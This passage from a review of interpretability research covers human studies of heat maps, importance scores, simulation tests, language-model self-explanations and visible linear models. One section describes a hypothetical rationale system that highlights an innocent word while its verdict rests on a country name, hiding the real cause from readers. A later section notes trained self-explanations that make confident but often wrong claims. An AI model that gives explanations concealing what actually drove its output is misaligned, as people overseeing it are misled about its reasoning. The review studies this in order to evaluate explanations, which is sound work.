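where x₀ is a neutral reference case. If b is positive, the word will probably seem too important, so the program makes it a little paler, and if b is negative, a little darker. Changing one word alters the rank of the others, so the program goes round the sentence many times.

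With corrected colours, ratings no longer drifted during the session, but this is weak evidence that the correction helped, because the drift was not significant with the ordinary heat map in this experiment either. The correction also replaced the old effect of word length with a different one that was just as large, and it made pale words seem more important overall. The corrected colours no longer match the scores, so a reader who compares shades with a colour key will get the wrong numbers. Bar charts look like the safer of the two remedies, although they fix only one problem.

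### From "this word mattered" to "the model thinks as I do"

People often explain a machine's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it, as they do with one another. If a translation program always translates "doctor" with a masculine word, a user may conclude that it believes all doctors are men. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call this social attribution and argue that it can make a faithful explanation misleading.

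In the kind of system that DeYoung and colleagues describe, one part highlights some of the text and another part receives only those highlights and produces an answer. Researchers usually call these highlights faithful. A reader is likely to take them for either a summary of the text made before an answer was chosen or evidence supporting a decision, but they may be neither.

Suppose a reviewer enjoyed a film about the history of Iran but was disappointed that it was so short. The system wrongly classes the review as negative and highlights "disappointed". The selecting part reached that verdict because it has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews, and it would have reached the opposite verdict if the film had been about Hawaii. But it learned what to highlight from human examples, and people avoid giving a country's name as their reason. So it passes on "disappointed",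 and the answering part also classes the review as negative. The highlight correctly shows what the answering part was given, but a reader would take the error for an innocent misreading of "disappointed" and miss the role of "Iran".

The film review is invented, but Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether real systems could encode a decision in their highlighting in a similar way. They trained a separate network to guess a system's answer from the pattern of highlighting, with all the words removed. For film reviews it was right 54% or 69% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 50% for random guessing. The pattern therefore carried some information about the answer that readers wouldn't think to look for, though this doesn't prove that the answering part of the system used it.

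One solution is to reverse the order, so that the model first answers from the full text and a second step then finds a passage that leads the same model to the same answer. Readers can safely treat such a passage as evidence for the decision, but not as everything the model considered.

Jacovi and Goldberg didn't study readers, so their argument explains how a faithful highlight could mislead someone but not how often that would happen. The slightly higher ratings for emotional words in the first colour experiment fit their account, but they don't show that people believed the model reasons like a person.

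There is stronger evidence that people infer more from importance scores than the scores contain. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people in the UK several kinds of explanation for simple models that predict the risk of a disease. One was a bar chart of how much a model relied on facts such as blood glucose and body mass index (BMI). The researchers calculated the bars directly from the model's parameters, so these charts were exact.

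When the question was about something the chart showed, such as which factor mattered most, 68% of people answered correctly. Participants also had to judge a statement that a higher BMI and more insulin would increase the predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer", because the bars show how much each factor matters but not in which direction. The paper's regression results imply that only about 20% gave that answer. Guessing among the three possible answers would have produced 33%, so most people must have actively drawn the wrong conclusion. Those who got it wrong were more confident than those who got it right.

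The statement is medically sensible, since a high BMI is associated with diabetes, so many participants may have assumed that the model had learned what they already knew. People most often read too much into the charts they found easy to understand. Fewer people could follow an explanation of the form "with these changes, your result would have been different", but they were more likely to notice what the explanation left out.

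### Whether expertise protects

In that study, more educated participants were slightly better at noticing what was missing, but neither a technical background nor knowledge of machine learning made a clear difference. Few participants knew much about machine learning, though, so professionals might do better.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults in a census dataset and watched 11 data scientists each explore a model trained on it. Six had a model whose charts are exact because it adds up one curve for each input. The other five had SHAP scores for a more complicated model, and nobody had tested how faithful those scores were.

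To create one of the six problems, the experimenters had replaced the true age with 38 for a tenth of the people with high incomes, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average. The charts correctly showed a sharp peak at 38, but only four of the 11 participants found this suspicious. One participant remarked that 38 seemed to have the highest influence on income and that this "makes sense". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

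Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience and asked them what the axes of the charts meant. For charts of single predictions, 5.6% described the score axis accurately and another 16.4% were partly right. About 23% just repeated the label, and more than half didn't understand it at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions. Nearly half of the participants had seen charts on which the experimenters had scrambled the input names, so the survey didn't only test correct scores. But scrambling the names doesn't change what the axis means, so it probably doesn't explain these answers.

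In the survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately. They were also less willing to put the model into service, which was the right decision because the data were faulty. Participants read the exact charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, and those who read the charts well tended to be more confident that they understood them. Xuan and colleagues found the same link between accuracy and confidence for facts that an explanation contains, but people were overconfident when they had to recognise what an explanation leaves out.

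Knowing the subject, as opposed to machine learning, can create its own difficulty. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend various image classifiers. Each classifier came with a heat map and a faithfulness score. The heat map covered either the right part of the picture or an irrelevant part, and the score was either very high, such as 0.95, or very low, such as 0.05. The researchers invented both the maps and the scores, and participants learned what the score meant before they began.

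If a heat map with a score of 0.95 highlights the wrong part of a chest X-ray, a doctor has good reason to reject the model. At a score of 0.05, the map is almost no guide to what the model used, so its position should hardly matter. But in a study by Han and colleagues, doctors rated models 1.1 points higher, on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend), when a low-scoring map covered the right part of the lung. When the map was in the right place, raising its score from very low to very high added only 0.8 points, which was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

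The effect doesn't require medical training. After a short lesson on telling male butterflies from females, the students responded in much the same way to pictures of butterflies. On chest X-rays, which they couldn't interpret, the position of the map made almost no difference to them. Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople rely on the faithfulness score instead, but their evidence is weak. Only one of the four comparisons was significant, and the score barely affected the students' ratings on the X-rays.

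## Whether explanations help people predict a model

Someone can misread a few shades on a heat map and still have a good idea of what the model will do. Researchers test this by showing people explanations and then asking them to predict the model's outputs. These simulation tests are easy to do badly, and the mistakes usually make explanations look more useful than they are.

### What a fair test needs

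Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, combined four precautions that no earlier test had used together. They tested two neural networks, one that sorted film reviews into positive and negative with about 81% accuracy, and one that predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

People learn a lot about a model just by seeing what it does. Participants could predict about 63% of the film-review model's outputs before they saw any explanations. Hase and Bansal measured everyone's accuracy before and after adding explanations so that they wouldn't credit the explanations with accuracy participants already had.

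Some explanations also reveal the model's prediction. LIME's display includes an estimate of the model's output, so anyone who sees it for a review can read off the prediction for that review. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on new inputs (the forward test) or on altered versions of the explained inputs (the counterfactual test).

A participant could also do well by ignoring the model and classifying the reviews themselves. With a model that is right 81% of the time, someone who classified every review correctly would predict 81% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, which cut that strategy's score to 50%. Half of the alterations in the counterfactual test changed the output, so repeating the original answer would also score 50%.

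Finally, participants had to answer every question. Some methods produce rules that cover very few inputs, such as "if the review contains 'bittersweet', the output is positive". If people could skip every review without that word, a rule useless for most reviews would get an excellent score.

Everyone answered the same questions before and after seeing explanations, and there was no control group that answered twice without them. Practice, or a second look at the examples, could therefore have raised the second score. That would make the explanations seem more helpful than they were, but most of them did poorly anyway.

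### Which explanations helped

The participants were students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They made 2,166 predictions in 39 sessions. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples and predicted the outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated their predictions without looking back.

Each session used one of five kinds of explanation. LIME listed up to five words or facts with their estimated weights. Anchor gave a rule under which the output would almost always stay the same. Decision Boundary changed the input step by step until the output flipped. Prototype was a network that classified each input by its most similar stored example and showed people that example. Composite combined the other four.

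Hase and Bansal reported no faithfulness scores for these explanations, but two of the methods each described one aspect of the model exactly. The Decision Boundary steps came from running the model, and the Prototype network does choose the class of the most similar example.

The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points. The first two columns and the last two divide the same predictions in different ways.

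| Explanation | Film reviews | Census data | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, about one should reach significance by chance even if no method worked, so the evidence for those two isn't strong. The margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points, so the study could have missed small benefits from some of the other methods.

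Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Composite explanations of the census model scored 5.1, one of the highest averages, but improved prediction accuracy by only 0.3 points. In the counterfactual test on film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range was similar on census data. Ratings may be weakly linked to usefulness, but developers who chose explanations by their ratings would have little reason to expect better predictions.

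Individual cases suggest why some explanations failed. The model classed "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It classed an altered version, which began "A teary film" and ended "vibrant with devoid events", as negative. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" makes the output positive, which is no help once that word is gone. LIME listed five words, all with tiny weights, so readers had little reason to expect that changing three of them would flip the output. Only 7 of 13 predictions were right, and no explanation improved on the baseline.

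People made better predictions when an explanation identified something that the alteration did not change. For example, LIME marked "funny" and "moment" as the main positive words in "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two". Both words remained when the sentence was changed to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", and the model's output stayed positive. With LIME or Prototype explanations, correct predictions rose from three out of six to five out of six.

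### Information that people did not use

When an explanation doesn't help, it may lack the necessary information, or people may be unable to extract it. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tried to distinguish the two by training software on the same material people saw. If the software can answer the question people were asked, the material must contain the necessary information.

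One of their questions was whether increasing a particular input would increase the model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP scores cannot reliably answer this question. With SHAP scores, the software was right only 65% of the time, even after 1,000 training examples, and people were right 41% of the time, no better than guessing. With LIME, the software was right 93% of the time after four examples. People averaged 69% after 15 practice questions with feedback, because many, but not all, had learned to use the scores.

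Another question was whether someone had filled in missing ages with the average, the fault that most of the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues overlooked. Some participants saw exact charts like the ones in that study. Given charts based on 1,000 people's records, the software was always right. People who saw the charts were right 64% of the time, compared with 41% for those who saw only the model's outputs. About a third of the verdicts from people with charts were therefore still wrong, even though the charts were exact and contained the answer.

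The software also did much better than Hase and Bansal's students, but the comparison isn't fair. When the software predicted the model's output on an input, it was given an explanation for that input, and the students in the forward test were not.

### Changing the output by editing the text

Sixteen examples may be too few to learn much about a model, and several of Hase and Bansal's students struggled to remember what they had learned. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) let 173 online workers experiment with models that detect fake hotel reviews. People are only slightly better than chance at this task, so few participants would have had firm expectations about what the models should do.

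Participants first guessed whether the model would call a review fake or genuine. They then had three minutes to edit the review to make the model less confident, without changing the experience the reviewer described. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but they could not invent rude staff. The model's confidence updated as they typed. They saw explanations on the 20 training reviews but not on the 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews.

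One model was linear, meaning it gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. Its explanation highlighted words by their exact weights. The other was BERT, a language model that reads words in context. Some participants saw LIME or integrated gradients scores for BERT. Arora and colleagues did not test how faithful these scores were. Other participants saw the weights of a linear stand-in, which was trained on BERT's answers to about 13,700 other reviews and had a fidelity of 88.2%. One group also got a list of the stand-in's 20 strongest words for each class.

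| Model | Explanation during training | Outputs guessed correctly | Fall in confidence on test reviews (points) | Test reviews whose label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear | Exact weights | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT | Stand-in's weights | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
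| BERT | Stand-in's weights and word list | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

None of the explanations clearly improved people's guesses, not even the exact weights of the linear model. While participants could see those weights, they changed the label of 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% without them. But most of that advantage disappeared on the test reviews.

The stand-in with its word list helped by far the most, and its advantage over no explanation was clearly more than chance. But it was hardly a faithful account of how BERT works, since it ignores context and disagreed with BERT on about 12% of reviews. It gave participants information that applied to every review, while LIME and integrated gradients explain one review at a time, so participants had to work out for themselves which words would matter in the next one.

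We can't tell from this study how much of the benefit came from the stand-in and how much from the list, because nobody received a list based on LIME or integrated gradients. Without the list, the stand-in's advantage on test reviews was small enough to be due to chance. A fairer comparison would give every group a summary of the whole model.

Still, the edits provide evidence that measuring fidelity cannot provide. When people added or removed the listed words, BERT's confidence changed, so the stand-in had found words that BERT responds to, not just words that tend to appear alongside them. The law students who read the misleading bail rules could not run this check.

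The word list made people better at changing BERT's output but no better at predicting it. People can lower the model's confidence if they know a few influential words, but to predict its answer they have to weigh those words against everything else in the review. Participants did pay attention to the highlights. With LIME, 67% of the first words they replaced were among the fifth of words highlighted most strongly, yet they did no better than people without explanations.

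### Explanations that the model writes itself

A language model can explain its answers in sentences, which often imply something about its answers to other questions. Chen and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 about the BLT in Casablanca, used two measures of how well such explanations prepare a reader for related questions. Let C be the set of follow-up questions for which the explanation implies an answer. Then

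precision = share of questions in C on which the model gives the implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions in C

Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If the model does, the explanation is precise, even though penguins cannot fly. An explanation is more general when it applies to a wider variety of questions, so "humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork".

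Chen and colleagues used language models to write ten follow-up questions for each explanation, and people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied. On yes/no questions that require general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning was no more precise than a reason given after the answer. How convincing people found an explanation was almost unrelated to its precision (a correlation of about 0.01), even though people agreed with one another moderately well about how convincing explanations were (0.39).

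There was no baseline, so these figures don't show that the explanations helped. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so a reader who ignored the explanations and predicted the correct answer to every follow-up might have done nearly as well. Precision also leaves out the more than 40% of follow-ups that the explanations didn't cover. A very narrow explanation can therefore be perfectly precise, like the narrow rules that Hase and Bansal's forced answers were meant to expose. Generality shows only some of this problem because it measures how varied the covered questions are, not how many there are.

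In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth added the baseline of predictions made without an explanation. They told 28 volunteers how a "robot", actually GPT-4, had answered a yes/no question, and asked them to predict its answer to a follow-up. The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Nobody had tested the explanations for faithfulness. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, but average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5.

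| How the follow-up differed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added a relevant fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term, such as "car" with "sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Changed an assumption, such as a king becoming a president | 36% | 40% |
| Changed a quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
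| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

Each row covers 100 questions, so the biggest improvement was six more correct answers, and the overall gain could easily be due to chance. Confidence rose much more. On questions with a changed assumption, people did worse than guessing even with the explanation.

The volunteers' written comments suggest when explanations help. Volunteers predicted well when the explanation stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned a national programme of free and cheap school lunches, and a volunteer used it to work out GPT-4's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations helped less when the follow-up changed something they hadn't covered. One explanation described a purchase as possible "if all conditions align", and when the conditions changed, the volunteer couldn't tell whether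 GPT-4 would still answer that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737.

Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct guess. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The inference was reasonable, but the comparison didn't determine how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up question.

### Language models as substitute readers

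Hong and Roth also gave explanations to two language models acting as judges, a cheaper substitute for human readers. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. On the questions that people answered, a judge made the same yes/no prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, and random guesses would match about half the time. Some of the judges' gain may have come from answering more often rather than predicting better. Hong and Roth report how often the judges made a guess, which suggests that the judges could decline to answer.

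Chen and colleagues had found much better agreement. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But they asked what an explanation logically implies, which is a narrower task than predicting what a model will do, so good agreement on it doesn't guarantee good agreement on predictions.

The most favourable evidence for written explanations comes from language-model readers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differed in one or two facts. Five language models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The gain is expressed as a share of the possible improvement:

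normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The normalised gain is the share of prediction errors that explanations remove. If they raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, they remove 6 of every 20 errors, so the gain is 0.3. Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, and accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, so they seem to contain some information specific to that model.

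However, about 6% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one road dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle of "not taking active measures". When the men and women swapped places, it swerved, though a careful reader of its explanation would have predicted that it would drive straight on.

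Part of the benefit may have little to do with the model being explained. In a later paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth used questions about Wikipedia passages. Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning improved a judge's predictions of Llama 3's answers by 24 percentage points. The same reasoning improved predictions of two other models' answers by an average of 18 points, presumably because it told the judge about the passage. In one example, the reasoning says that the passage doesn't mention the office that the follow-up question asks about, which makes it easy to predict the model's response that there is no answer.

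The paper also put importance scores into words. Naming the most important sentence improved the judge's predictions by 10 to 17 points, depending on the model, while naming the most important word made almost no difference. Rewriting the scores as more fluent prose helped very little.

A language model used as a substitute reader can also score well by doing the task itself. Poché and colleagues found this in September 2026 when they re-examined *ConSim* (2025), an automated test in which a language model sees explained examples and then predicts a classifier's outputs on new inputs. The classifier had got half of the new inputs wrong, so always giving the correct answer would score 0.5. Language models that knew only the task and the class names scored above 0.7, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

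Even the quality of the explanations seemed to matter little. For a classifier that sorts biographies by profession, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another used "scholarship" and "professor". Both scored 0.712 on average. Explicitly telling the language model to imitate the classifier generally worsened its score.

To prevent this, ConSim can replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the language model has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. But Poché and colleagues showed that explanations then score better if they reveal the hidden names. An "explanation" consisting only of the word "surgeon" whenever the classifier chose that class beat every real concept-based method, even though it gave no information about how the classifier decides.

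An automated score can therefore overstate or understate how much an explanation helps people. A high score may only reflect the language model's own skill at the task, or an explanation that leaks the labels. A small gain doesn't prove that an explanation would be useless to people, because the language model may hardly have used it. Poché and colleagues recommend testing mainly on the classifier's mistakes, choosing tasks that the language model can't easily solve, and including a deliberately leaky explanation for comparison. The problem may be less severe with other models or tasks, because they tested fairly small language models without step-by-step reasoning, and explanations helped more on a harder task with easily confused emotions.

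Researchers still use models in place of human readers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, published in November 2026, trains a separate model on each type of explanation and compares its predictions with those of a model trained without explanations. This comparison provides a baseline, but it still measures what software can extract from the explanations, and Chen, Johnson and colleagues found that people can extract much less.

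Stronger language models sometimes use explanations, but this doesn't guarantee better predictions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviour from real conversations and tested which edits to the prompt would change it. For instance, Gemma 3, an open model, usually misread what a short piece of code would do when its inputs were named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 responses in 30 to 1 in 30. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.8, had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour, with or without tools that describe Gemma's internal activity.

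None of the three tools improved its predictions overall. They changed some of its answers, mostly towards "this edit will have no effect". With one tool, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. The tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other in only 3 of 479 cases.

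Karvonen and colleagues also used the results of these experiments to train models to explain their own behaviour. The trained explanations helped weak language models predict what an edit would do, but misled strong ones because the confident, specific claims in the explanations were often wrong.

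## Why people missed errors in a fully visible model

Some experiments use a model simple enough to show on the screen in full, so the explanation is exact.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in the US. Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with help from a linear model that gave each input a fixed weight, called a coefficient.

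### The same predictions with and without the formula

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its number of bedrooms and its distance from the subway. The model used either all eight or only two, bathrooms and floor area. Some participants saw its coefficients, while others saw only which facts it used. The two-input formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

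The eight-input version kept these three numbers and added six more terms. The experimenters rounded all predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price. Any difference in how people treated those prices therefore had to come from how the experimenters presented the model.

In the first experiment, about 1,000 people saw one of these four displays and another 252 had no model. Everyone practised on ten apartments, learning the real price each time, and then estimated the prices of twelve more. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual, and the model badly overpriced them.

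### An apartment with three bathrooms

The final apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The two-input formula gives

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

which participants saw as $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the same apartment would come to $816,000. The two extra bathrooms nearly double the price, even though they leave less room for everything else. In this formula a bathroom is worth as much as 350 square feet of floor, which is almost half the apartment.

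The formula works better for ordinary apartments because those with more bathrooms are usually larger. Of the 20 ordinary apartments in the experiment, none had three bathrooms. Five had two bathrooms, and each of those had at least two bedrooms and 1,140 square feet.

Anyone who could see the coefficients had the information to work this out. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented the apartment because they could see from the coefficients that the model overvalued bathrooms. They expected people who saw the coefficients to be better at catching the error.

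### Better predictions of the model, worse correction

People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst on ordinary apartments, where their guesses were on average $129,000 further off than the two-input group's. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) also found, in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, that the size of a visible set of rules affected how well laypeople could predict its output.

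Understanding the model didn't help people use its advice. On the ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-input formula followed the model's prices no more closely than those who had the eight-input model with its coefficients hidden. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because participants were less accurate than the model on average. The average errors of the four groups given a model differed by at most $16,000, about 1% of the average price.

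On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the coefficients corrected the model less. Those with the two-input formula best understood what the model would do, yet their average estimate of $1.48 million was the closest of any group's to the model's mistaken $1.5 million.

The effect was statistically clear but not large. Variance tables in an early version of the paper by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues imply that showing people the coefficients brought their estimates about $37,000 closer to the model's price, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between participants. Having a model at all also did harm here, since all four groups with one valued the apartment more highly than people without one.

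A second experiment, with 750 new people, divided all the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The main results were the same. The model priced the three-bathroom apartment at $150,000, and people with the two-input formula put it at $146,000. The gap between visible and hidden coefficients was about 4% of the model's price, compared with 2.5% in the first experiment.

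Results for the other unusual apartment were less consistent. This real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model priced it at $1.19 million. Showing people the coefficients did not significantly change how far they moved from the model's price in either experiment, but it made their estimates less accurate in both. These results can both be true because the first measure ignores direction. Someone who raises a price of $1.2 million to $1.4 million has moved as far as someone who lowers it to $1 million. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that two bathrooms may not have been unusual enough to produce the full effect.

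### Overload or anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people who saw the coefficients missed the odd combination of rooms because there was too much on the screen. They call this information overload, by which they mean that the details competed for visual attention, not that the numbers were hard to remember.

Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they made their own estimates. People who saw the two-input formula had usually guessed the model's high prediction accurately, so the number on their screen was high. People who weren't shown coefficients had often guessed lower because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout.

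In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model. They then reviewed each apartment again, with the model's prediction and their own first estimate on the screen. This time, visible coefficients made no significant difference on either unusual apartment, and participants shown the coefficients were better at correcting the model than in the earlier experiments. Either explanation would fit this result, because participants had already looked closely at each apartment, which should reduce overload, and they could now see their own estimate of the price.

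The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between people with the visible two-input model and people with the hidden eight-input model. So it wasn't just because of how the experimenters had measured it that they earlier found the simple formula didn't make people follow the advice more closely.

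The fourth experiment could better distinguish the two causes. All 800 participants used the two-input model and never guessed its predictions, so they had no guess to anchor on. The experimenters showed half of them a red warning above each unusual apartment, pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take it into account. They also added a more extreme apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, for which the formula gives a price of $1.14 million.

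| Experiment | People | What was different | Correction of three-bathroom apartments when coefficients were visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | People guessed the model's prediction first | Less |
| 2 | 750 | As in experiment 1, with prices divided by ten | Less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4, without warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's prediction | Less |
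| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No significant difference |

Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than people who didn't, so the effect doesn't depend on anchoring to a guess. The warning made people correct the model more, and for the 726-square-foot apartment it nearly eliminated the difference between the two groups. For the smaller apartment, the results don't rule out a modest difference.

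This is good evidence that attention matters, but it doesn't establish overload as the cause. Nobody tracked where participants looked or asked what they had noticed. The warning also told people to allow for the layout, which could have helped someone who had noticed the three bathrooms but assumed the formula handled them correctly.

In the first two experiments, people who saw two coefficients corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment least. Overload alone doesn't easily explain this, because it should have affected people who saw eight coefficients more. Anchoring could explain it, because the two-coefficient group had guessed the model's high price most accurately. People who saw eight coefficients may also have trusted the model less. They followed it least on ordinary apartments, and their model had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, which may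 have looked like a mistake. Anchoring therefore probably added to the effect in the first two experiments, although the fourth produced the effect without anchoring.

People may also have adopted the formula as their own idea of what apartments are worth. In a small pilot for the third experiment, participants who had seen the model's predictions for earlier apartments estimated each new price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-input formula gave first estimates closer to the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that they had learned the coefficients. Someone who has learned that a bathroom is worth $350,000 will be less surprised by a price of $1.5 million, so an exact explanation could teach people the model's mistake along with what it gets right. If this happened in the fourth experiment, though, a short warning was enough to overcome most of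 the effect.

### Experts and other visible models

The participants were laypeople paid a flat fee regardless of accuracy, so they had little reason to study the formula. The clearest differences in how much they corrected the model come from two invented apartments, which it overpriced for the same reason. Neither has a real selling price, but the model's prices were almost certainly too high. An estate agent might have spotted the overpricing at once.

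Experts can overlook problems in a visible model, as most of the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues did when they accepted a suspicious peak at age 38. They can also struggle to use even a very small formula. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, tested 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan Chase on logistic regressions with two inputs. A logistic regression adds up its inputs like the house-price formula, but then uses an S-shaped curve to turn the total into a probability, so the same coefficient can change the probability by different amounts for different people.

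In an example from the paper, Alice's predicted risk is 10% and Bob's is 25%. Raising one input by one unit multiplies the odds by five for both. Alice's risk rises to about 36%, while Bob's rises to 62.5%, above the 50% line for "high risk". Few people could see this from the coefficient of 1.61.

Participants saw the coefficients and the model's current output, and had to say how the output would change if one input changed. Many worked out that a coefficient's sign gave the direction. When asked for the approximate size of the change, they most often answered "don't know", and only a few answers were right. Their success rate was between 23 and 50 percentage points higher with a version of the model that replaced the curve with straight lines, so that the same change in an input always added the same amount to the risk, up to a limit of 100%.

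However, Dervovic and colleagues didn't tell participants what kind of formula the coefficients belonged to. Participants had seen some practice examples but were missing this part of the model, so the test was harder than the one in the house-price experiments. It also measured only how well people could predict the model's outputs, not whether they could catch its errors.

A more recent experiment found no sign that a visible model makes decisions worse in ordinary cases. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time, with a bonus for accuracy. Half saw exact charts of how each input affected the model's prediction. Among those who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% of people with charts used it, compared with 60% of those without. Their average errors were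 109 bikes with charts and 116 without. Neither difference was significant, and Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would need about 1,300 people to reliably detect such a small effect on accuracy.

Letting people adjust the model's prediction by up to 50 bikes had a much clearer effect, raising the share who chose to use the model from 51% to 74%. The experiment doesn't contradict the house-price results, because it didn't test unusual cases. Participants also saw the charts only once, before they began, so the charts couldn't distract them while they made predictions.

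Seeing how a model works can also make people reject advice they should take. In a field experiment, employees of a large fashion company accepted recommendations less often from a model they could inspect than from one they couldn't (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022, *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*). MIT Sloan's summary of the research suggests that people who can see a model's workings may believe they understand them, which could make them more willing to overrule it.

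## Why explanations make people agree with wrong answers

An explanation can make people follow a model less, as happened at the fashion company, or more. Whether that improves their decisions depends on which answers they start to accept or reject. If there are only two possible answers, such as "fake" or "genuine", then

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

where p is how often the model is right, a is how often people accept its right answers, and b is how often they accept its wrong ones.

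Suppose an explanation makes people more likely to agree with a model in general, raising a from 85% to 92% and b from 50% to 70%. The table shows what happens in 1,000 decisions with a good model and a poor one.

| | Model right 80% of the time, no explanation | Same model, with explanation | Model right 50% of the time, no explanation | Same model, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 680 | 736 | 425 | 460 |
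| Wrong answers rejected | 100 | 60 | 250 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 79.6% | 67.5% | 61% |

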